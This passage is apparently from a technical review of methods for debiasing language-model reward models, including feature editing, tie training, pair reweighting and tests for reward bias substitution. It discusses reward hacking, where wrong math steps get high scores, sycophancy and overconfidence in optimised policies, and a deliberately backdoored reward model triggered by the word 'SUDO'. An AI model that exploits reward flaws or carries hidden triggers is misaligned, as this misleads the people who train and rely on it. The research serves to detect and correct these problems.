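The formula requires E[Y|X = x, Z = z] for both values of z. If Z is a property of the text itself, such as length, one of these is undefined, because shortening a long answer changes x.

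*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a different causal graph, in which the text affects the reward both directly and through neurons that respond to a feature such as length. This makes Z a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. The researchers ask what the rewards would be if two responses were equivalent in the feature. This is a direct effect, the effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed.

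Under either graph in the λ example, holding Z at any value or averaging over it leaves a gap of 1 − λ between right and wrong texts, but the interpretation depends on the graph. If Z is a common cause, the association through Z is not an effect of the text, so removing it gives a better estimate of the text's effect on the label. If Z is a mediator, the text influences the label partly through its length or style. Discarding that part of the effect is the developer's choice and does not follow from any causal theorem.

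The choice can also have a drawback when the target property affects the score through the feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete answers often require elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct. Removing everything that length adds to the score would remove some of the credit for completeness too.

Song and colleagues draw Z as a common cause, but the variable they adjust is an activation inside the reward model. The network computes its activations from a finished text, so an activation can't have caused the text and can only be on the path from the text to the score. Their procedure is therefore closer to estimating a direct effect within the model than to making a backdoor adjustment of the labels.

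### Editing features inside the reward model

The method, called Causal Reward Adjustment, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a weighted sum of many fixed directions, called features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property of the text. Song and colleagues had several language models solve problems from GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). They ran the 18,000 solutions, which contained over 190,000 steps, through the reward model and trained one autoencoder on the activations of each layer. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as the layer had activations.

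To find the features responsible for reward hacking, they labelled steps by hand. A step counted as hacked if it was mathematically wrong but had a high score, and as normal otherwise. For each feature they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference in its average activation between hacked and normal steps, divided by the standard error of that difference. They selected features with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.

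The adjustment first sorts a selected feature's activations across all steps into ranges and records the share of steps in each range. For each step to be scored, it then sets the feature to the midpoint of each range in turn, converts the edited features back into the reward model's activations, and runs the rest of the model. Finally, it averages the resulting scores, weighted by the shares. Suppose a feature has activation 0 in 70% of steps, 1 in 20% and 2 in 10%, and the reward model would give a certain step scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at these values. The step's adjusted score is 0.35 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.58, whatever the feature's original activation was.

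The formula for the edit gives all selected features the same value at once, a combination that may never occur in a real text. The autoencoder was also not very sparse. In the layer for which Song and colleagues show the training curve, about 3,600 features were active on average. The reward model is based on Mistral-7B, whose layers have 4,096 activations, so the autoencoder used nearly as many numbers as the original activations. A feature active alongside thousands of others is less likely to have a single meaning. Song and colleagues plot how the selected features' activations differ between hacked and normal steps, but they don't identify any of these features as a particular style, length or phrase.

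### Accuracy after the adjustment

Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide a beam search, which built solutions step by step and kept only the four highest-scoring partial solutions each time. They combined two reward models with three language models. Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, and average accuracy went from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Language model | MATH | GSM8K |
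|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 40.1% → 43.7% | 55.1% → 58.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 48.3% → 51.7% | 78.1% → 80.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 77.0% → 80.3% | 96.8% → 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 46.6% → 48.6% | 60.9% → 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53.9% → 56.4% | 80.1% → 82.1% |
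| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 78.1% → 80.6% | 96.5% → 97.0% |

The table has no error bars, but the direction is consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The gains are modest compared with the problem. On MATH, the adjustment removed about 7% of the errors. If 49.5% of the original errors contained hacked steps, as in the experiments overall, the adjustment fixed at most about one hacked case in seven. Replacing the Math-Shepherd reward model with the one by Zhang and colleagues, without any adjustment, raised average accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points, compared with 3.4 for adjusting Math-Shepherd.

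The adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of normal steps. A drop of this size matters only when two candidates have nearly equal scores. In Song and colleagues' illustrated example, the score of the step that wrongly equated a triangle's area with its perimeter fell much further, from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the right answer.

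As a control, they edited randomly chosen features in the same way, and the scores of both kinds of step stayed almost the same. This rules out that any such edit would have lowered the scores of hacked steps, but it doesn't show that the selected features are spurious. They were chosen because their activations differ between hacked and normal steps, so setting them to typical values should change the hacked steps more, as long as the features affect the score at all. Random features don't have this difference. The control also covers only scores, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy random edits would have produced.

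### What the t-test selects

The comparison between hacked and normal steps mixes two differences. Hacked steps have high scores and are all wrong, whereas many normal steps are right. A feature that detects errors and a feature that detects style will therefore both pass the test.

In the λ example with λ = 0.6, 300 of 1,000 texts have the feature. As before, 80% of these are right, compared with 40% of the others. The hacked texts are the 60 wrong ones with the feature, since they outscore right texts without it. All 60 have the spurious feature, compared with 26% of the remaining texts, which gives a t-statistic of about 52. All 60 are also wrong, compared with 45% of the rest, so a perfect error detector has a t-statistic of about 34. Both t-statistics are far above the threshold of 4. Averaging over both the spurious feature and the error detector would give every text the same score,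 making the reward model useless.

Song and colleagues' results show that this worst case didn't occur. If the edit had removed features that mainly detect errors, the scores of wrong steps would have risen, but they fell. The selected set could still include some useful features, or features that raise the score of any step that looks valid. Comparing wrong steps that scored high with wrong steps that scored low would be a cleaner test, because correctness would be the same in both groups.

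Other methods choose their features differently. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures a named feature, such as length, in each response and picks the neurons whose activations correlate with it most strongly. This doesn't depend on the reward model's errors, but correlations in the sample can mislead it. If good answers tend to be long, a neuron that detects quality will also correlate with length. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward ones are also longer, so the comparison may pick out length instead of better reasoning.

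*SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of responses written to differ in format or style, and suppresses the autoencoder features that respond to the difference. This is the most direct approach because the content is meant to stay the same. Its success depends on how well the rewriting preserves everything else, and other properties can easily change too, as when a model removed the typing errors from the film reviews it rewrote.

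Even a perfect choice of features wouldn't make the edited score equal to E[Y|X = x, Z = z], which describes labels. The edit shows how one network reacts to activations that no text produced. Suppose two activations, u and v, take the same value on every real text. A reward model that uses u and another that uses v can give identical scores and fit the labels equally well, but setting u to zero changes only the first model's scores. The labels don't determine which model training will produce, so they can't determine the result of the edit.

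### Reward models without human annotators

The causal explanation behind the method is that annotators reward certain styles, but neither of the reward models tested learned from human step labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to avoid human annotation altogether. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and labelled about 440,000 solutions by the eight-completion rule.

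To check the automatic labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step from a larger model, the automatic labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, which they attribute to false positives. The arithmetic supports this. If 10% of completions recover from a wrong step, the rule approves that step 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight.

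Zhang and colleagues used the same rule for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but discarded solutions where their language-model judge located the error differently. In an earlier trial, this filter kept only about 40% of the data.

These labels could explain high-scoring wrong steps more simply, since the rule counts errors that are easy to recover from as correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on 94 MATH solutions with a right answer but a faulty step. The Math-Shepherd reward model located the fault in 12.8% of them and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in 68.1%. The two models are built on different networks, but Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network separately on two public datasets. It located the fault in 9.6% of cases after training on the Math-Shepherd data and in 50.0% after training on human step labels. The datasets contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

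Automatic labels could also depend on style, because the model that writes the completions may continue more successfully from steps in a familiar format. The adjustment helped Math-Shepherd more than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (3.4 points against 2.3 on MATH), even though no person or model judged the writing to produce Math-Shepherd's labels. The gain is therefore weak evidence that annotators' taste caused the errors.

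The hand-labelled steps may also explain some of the improvement. The original labels recorded whether a completion reached the right answer, while the new ones recorded whether the step itself was valid, and the method uses this extra information to choose what to edit. Researchers could test how much the better labels contribute by giving the same hand-labelled steps to a simple correction that has no causal theory behind it.

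### Tests of other corrections

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a comparison of this kind for chatbot responses. The researchers made small changes to pairs of responses until a reward model that had ranked them correctly reversed its preference. They paraphrased the responses, or added a warning to the better one and praise to the worse one. They also studied a deliberately corrupted reward model that reverses its preferences when the prompt contains the word "SUDO". Such a planted trigger is called a backdoor, but it is unrelated to backdoor paths.

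Two attempted corrections use sparse autoencoders. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activations rise most when responses are altered without changing their substance. Because the substance stays the same, differences in correctness can't affect which features are selected, whereas they can in the t-test between hacked and normal steps. Residual correction adds a weighted sum of all the features to the original score. It learns the weights from altered pairs for which the right preference is known, with a penalty for changing the scores of unaltered responses.

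The table shows how often each correction restored the right preference in the corrupted reward model on pairs from HH-RLHF. Before correction, the rate was 0% by construction. The controls are steering with 200 random features and residual correction on the model's raw activations.

| Change to the input | Steering, selected features | Steering, random features | Residual, autoencoder features | Residual, raw activations |
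|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% | 26.6% | 18.6% |
| Added warning and praise | 50.4% | 27.0% | 92.0% | 74.9% |
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% | 21.3% | 14.0% |

The selected features clearly mattered for the trigger word, but for paraphrases the choice of features made almost no difference. The procedure stopped paraphrasing as soon as the preference reversed, so many of the wrong preferences probably had tiny margins, and almost any disturbance could reverse some of them again. Without the random control, a recovery rate of 35% would have looked like evidence that the selected features were responsible.

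Residual correction worked best on the added phrases, but most of its success didn't depend on the autoencoder, since the same correction on raw activations restored 74.9% of preferences. Much of the success came from the labelled examples. The learned correction was also partly specific to the phrases used in training. In another reward model, it restored 81.3% of preferences with those phrases and 68.7% with new ones.

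Suppressing features can damage a reward model's other judgements. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, steering with features chosen using paraphrases reduced one model's accuracy from 83.0% to 59.6%, while residual correction left it at 83.0%. Song and colleagues report no comparable test outside mathematics.

Some biases may be too complex for a simple edit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence, answer order and the styles of particular language models. A linear correction reduced the simpler biases without making the rewards less accurate, but others persisted. *BiasReducer* (2026) identifies another limit of earlier edits. They apply a fixed correction to a bias that the developer has specified in advance, so they can't help with a feature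 that nobody has noticed.

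## Retraining reward models to ignore the feature

A developer who can retrain a reward model can change the pairs it learns from or the loss it minimises. Either correction also tests whether the model favours a feature because the feature predicts the label. If so, weakening that relation before training should lower the feature's weight without lowering the weight on correctness. A successful correction doesn't show where the relation came from, though, because biased labels and an unbalanced sample of texts can produce the same weight.

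### Adding pairs in which the feature predicts nothing

Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced RRM ("robust reward model") in 2024. They add training pairs that contain off-topic responses, taken from other prompts. They label an on-topic response as better than an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses as a tie. An off-topic response keeps its length, formatting and tone but doesn't answer the question, so these features no longer predict the winner in the added pairs.

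The method doesn't require anyone to name the features in advance, but it works only on features that a response keeps when paired with a different prompt. Agreement with a user's false belief isn't one of them, because a response written for another prompt doesn't address that belief.

In a survey of such methods, Lamparth and colleagues report RRM's main result as a gain on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers that corrects for length. A 9-billion-parameter language model trained with RRM's scores had a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained with an ordinary reward model, and its answers were shorter. But RRM's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was 90.6%, down from 94.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the domain. The added pairs may also have contributed, since none of them pairs a right answer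 with a wrong answer to the same question.

Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, adds that contrast. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to a question should have, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Crome labels the better version in each pair as the winner. It also adds pairs that differ mainly in ways not on the list, and labels them as ties. With the same 9-billion-parameter model, Crome reached a win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary reward model. The list can introduce its own bias, however, because AI judges are biased too. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers far more often than people did.

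### Tie training

Moya and colleagues base their tie training on their analysis of how a spurious feature gains weight. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and choose the winner of each pair at random. All the labels have to be random, because if the response with the feature always won, the ties would teach the model to prefer it.

Let τ be the share of ties in the training data, and S the average squared difference in the feature within a tie. For ordinary pairs, the corresponding average is Σ_ZZ. Ties involve no difference in correctness, so they add only to the term for the feature. With one causal and one spurious feature, the linearised solution becomes

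θ_Z = (2/β)(Σ_TT μ_Z − Σ_TZ μ_T)/(Σ_TT(Σ_ZZ + c) − Σ_TZ²), where c = τS/(1 − τ)

The numerator is the same as without ties, but c makes the denominator larger. Ties therefore act like a penalty on large weights, applied only to the spurious feature. They shrink its weight without changing its sign or reducing it to zero.

For several spurious features that vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues prove that

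(weight with ties)/(weight without ties) ≤ (1 − τ)Σ_ZZ/((1 − τ)Σ_ZZ + τS)

where "weight" means the overall size of the spurious weights. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and S is five times Σ_ZZ, at most 37.5% of the spurious weight remains.

This is enough to repair the earlier example with an imperfect measure of correctness, where the feature had more weight (0.46) than the estimate of correctness (0.32). If each tie pairs an answer with a restyled copy, and both have the same estimate of correctness, then with 30% ties the weights become 0.24 for the feature and 0.39 for the estimate. The estimate now has more weight than the feature, as it should.

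Ties also counteract label bias, although Moya and colleagues assume that annotators ignore the feature. For example, annotators might give correctness a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 1.5. If the two are unrelated and each occurs in half the responses, solving the full loss shows that 20% ties are enough to make the learned weights equal, at about 0.88. The ties' random labels partly cancel the annotators' preference for the feature, but it is whoever builds the ties who decides that the feature shouldn't count.

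### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model that had to choose between hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance and rating. Five other attributes had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training data: building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. For ties, they used pairs of hotels that were nearly equal in quality but differed as much as possible in these five attributes.

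They measured accuracy on pairs like the training data, on pairs without the correlation, and on pairs with the correlation reversed:

| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Ordinary training made the model rely on attributes that had no effect on quality, so the experiment concerns correlations that arise from sampling. Training on ties removed most of the damage without worsening performance on familiar pairs. If the labels followed quality, an ideal learner would have ignored these attributes, so the model probably measured quality imperfectly or training stopped too early.

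The model did better on the reversed pairs than on pairs without the correlation, which doesn't fit the theory. If ties had only shrunk a positive weight on the attributes, it should have done worst on the reversed pairs. The test sets may differ in how close the hotels are in quality, but comparing the two training methods on the same test avoids this problem.

Ties also raised accuracy on reversed pairs to about 70% in the neural-network experiment, where it had stayed near 25% however much data the researchers added.

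Both experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew the quality of every response. For chatbot answers, someone has to find or write equally good pairs, which takes judgement that biased annotators may lack. Moya and colleagues say that near-ties are good enough, but that constructing ties automatically is an open problem. They suggest rewriting answers to change likely spurious features, such as length or formatting. If the spurious feature is unknown, they suggest pairing responses across prompts, much as RRM does.

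### Choosing the most useful ties

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out how much each tie would help a model already trained on ordinary pairs. Let m be the difference between the scores that this model gives to the two responses in a tie, and d the difference in their spurious features. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of the tie's loss is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) d

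If m is zero, the model already gives both responses the same reward, so the tie doesn't change the weights. For the same d, a tie with m = 2 produces a gradient 7.6 times as large as one with m = 0.2.

Some ties push the model to rely more on spurious features. Predicting which ties will do this requires the second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of compute to estimate for a large network. A simpler rule that needs less compute is to pick the ties with the largest |m|. The researchers prove that, to first order, no other rule based on these score differences does better on average if the differences d are normally distributed with covariance proportional to that in the ordinary pairs.

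They tested the rule that needs less compute on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using two tasks. The first was a version of the hotel problem with seven irrelevant attributes. In the second, the safe response in each pair always won and usually contained more copies of an inserted emoji. Each tie in this second task compared a safe response containing emojis with the same response without them. With 500 ties chosen by the rule, accuracy on reversed pairs was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% when the ties were picked at random.

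The rule could backfire outside such controlled tasks. Suppose a rewrite meant to change only the style also makes the answer worse. A good model will then score the two versions differently, so the rule will favour that pair and teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

### Reweighting the existing pairs

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) choose the weights by their predicted effect on RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the wrong answer has it in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

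Starting from a trained reward model, the researchers sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data. They then calculate, across these copies,

χ_ij = −Cov(loss on benchmark split i, loss on training pair j − average training loss)

If the copies that do relatively well on pair j also do well on Hard pairs, this number is negative for the Hard split, and giving pair j more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The new weight of pair j is

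w_j = 1 + α(χ⁺d)_j

Here d lists the desired changes in the three losses, and α sets the strength of the correction. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in weights that would produce d if the losses responded linearly. Wang and colleagues used d = (2, −1, −2) to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs with a negative weight.

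They applied this to a reward model with 9 billion parameters and 74,508 training pairs from the Skywork collection. The table gives its accuracy, with RewardBench 2 as a more general test:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |

If Z is the more elaborate style and each accuracy is treated as a Bradley–Terry probability, the model aT + bZ implies log-odds of about a + b for Easy pairs, a for Normal pairs and a − b for Hard pairs. The original accuracies fit this pattern well, with a = 0.88 and b = 1.13. After reweighting, a is 0.80 and b is 0.38. The correction removed about two-thirds of the preference for style and left the weight on correctness almost unchanged, as the diagnosis predicts. It didn't make the reward model better at recognising right answers, and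 the gain on Hard pairs came with an equally large loss on Easy ones.

Neither benchmark is an independent test. The researchers calculated the weights from RM-Bench losses and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing d and α.

Reweighting also removed some preferences that a developer would want to keep. On safety questions that a chatbot should answer, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. In these pairs, length went along with a real difference in quality, but their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. After the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the improvement on Hard pairs remained.

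A more detailed target, with separate losses for five kinds of question, avoided most of this damage. It raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 10.2 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

Estimating χ took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the resulting weights also worked for related models. They improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points in a model from another family, so the weights partly reflect how a particular kind of network learns from the data.

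### Changing the objective

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Its method, called causal rewards, groups texts by a feature such as length and penalises differences between the groups in the model's internal representation. The penalty is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

E[k(h, h′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(h, g)]

Here h and h′ are the representations of two random texts with the feature, g and g′ are the representations of two random texts without it, and k measures similarity. The expression is zero if the representations have the same distribution in both groups.

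Equal distributions are the wrong goal if the feature correlates with quality. In the λ example, texts with the feature are right twice as often as texts without it. The ideal representation, which records only correctness, would therefore differ between the groups, and the penalty would push the model away from it. A conditional penalty avoids this by comparing only texts with the same label, but it works fully only if the labels are right. At λ = 0.3, 93% of approved texts with the feature are right, compared with 100% of those without it, so the ideal representation would still incur a small penalty.

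Lamparth and colleagues report that, on film and restaurant reviews, the unconditional penalty reduced bias and raised accuracy after reinforcement learning, while the conditional penalty lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points. Some accuracies with the ordinary reward model were below 50%, so a failed training run could also explain the drop.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and predicts the reward from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict the reward from the non-causal part, and the method discourages that part from containing anything that helps the prediction. This division doesn't by itself identify the spurious feature. If annotators prefer long answers, length helps to predict their labels, so both training objectives push length into the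 causal part. Keeping it out requires a further assumption or source of information.

### When one bias replaces another

Successfully correcting a reward model for one spurious feature still leaves others in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a system optimised against the corrected reward may then exploit one of those, which they call reward bias substitution.

To classify the outcomes, they compare a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward, using the same starting policy and β. They look at the change in average true reward, and at whether the average level of any spurious feature other than the target changes:

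| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to fit it. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgements may succeed where one fitted to AI judgements fails.

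The standard for success is very strict. A feature that is spurious by Lamparth and colleagues' definition can still be more common in good answers. A correction that improves answers will therefore often change such features too, and its success then counts as contaminated under the taxonomy.

### Identical test scores, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. Their proof uses a reward with three parts, length (L), confidence (C) and quality (Q). The learned reward is L + C + Q, the true reward is Q, and the correction removes L.

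In the test data, the three properties are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the starting policy's responses they are also normal with variance 1, but they may be correlated. Optimising a reward of this kind shifts the average of each property by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing L from the reward therefore changes

average confidence by −Cov₀(L, C)/β
average quality by −Cov₀(L, Q)/β

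where Cov₀ is the covariance among the starting policy's responses. Four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Cov₀(L, C) | Cov₀(L, Q) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | Success |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | Contaminated success |
| 1/2 | Slightly above 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 1/2 | Overcorrection |

The test data and both rewards are the same in all four cases, so every test score is too, even one that uses the true quality of each response. In the last case, the starting policy's longer answers are also better, so rewarding length had been improving quality, and the correction removes that benefit.

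In the third case confidence falls, because longer answers were also more confident. This still counts as substitution under the taxonomy, which includes changes in either direction, although no bias grows in place of another. If Cov₀(L, C) is changed to −1/2, confidence rises instead, so the proof also covers that more worrying case.

The result depends on test data that differ from the starting policy's outputs. A developer who knows β and tests on samples from the starting policy can weight those samples by exp(r/β) to estimate the effect of optimisation. The estimate is unreliable if optimisation favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. Ordinary benchmarks are also informative, though not conclusive. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61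 with those of reinforcement learning.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response. Each figure after training is an average over four runs:

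| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, the model gave shorter answers and got more trivia questions wrong. Its stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%, but the drop is statistically significant. Training without the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the drop.

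Lamparth and colleagues call this harmful substitution of confidence for length. The harm is clear, but the evidence for substitution is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. They suggest that penalising length removes hedging, which reward models tend to score lower anyway, but they didn't test whether the reward model's higher scores for confidence caused the change. Unpenalised training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the larger penalty cut them to 22 tokens below the original length. Accuracy could therefore have dropped mainly because the penalty shortened the responses too much.

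Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, but it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the reinforcement-learning experiment.

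### Testing the optimised model's own outputs

A correction can pass the test it was designed for and still fail in use. One published method subtracts the average trend of reward with length, without any retraining. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to a set of prompts. But it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses best-of-N compares.

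They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward, with best-of-N or brief reinforcement learning, and examining what it writes. Developers should measure true quality along with length, confidence, sycophancy and other features that the correction didn't target, and repeat the test with at least two starting policies. They should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, since halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. If quality falls, developers can apply only part of the correction to see whether it was merely too strong.

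A second theorem states that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because the measurements are the quantities that define each category. In practice, though, developers rarely know the true reward and have to use a substitute. In the length-penalty experiment, the multiple-choice questions would have shown no harm. The test can also rule out substitution only among the features that someone thought to measure.

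None of the 30 published corrections surveyed by Lamparth and colleagues has enough evidence to count as a success by this standard. With five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five this evidence comes from the survey's own re-tests. Another twelve improved the optimised model's results but lacked the required measurements of other features. For the remaining thirteen, no test isolated the correction's effect on the quality of the optimised model's outputs.

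RRM, Crome and causal rewards are among the twelve, as is the adjustment by Song and colleagues. The survey doesn't cover the other methods in the table, whose published tests use fixed pairs:

| Method | Quality of optimised outputs | Other features measured in those outputs |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Improved | Length, which is also a target |
| Crome | Improved | Length and refusals |
| Causal rewards | Improved with the unconditional penalty | None |
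| Tie training, with or without selection | Not tested | None |
| Patterning | Not tested | None |

Answers optimised against Crome were about 4% shorter than those optimised against an ordinary reward model. In a separate best-of-N test, selecting responses with Crome raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the optimised answers, and they used only one starting policy.

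The available evidence also doesn't show that factored representations pass the test. The analyses cover length and sycophancy, two biases the method was meant to remove, but the test also requires measuring other features.
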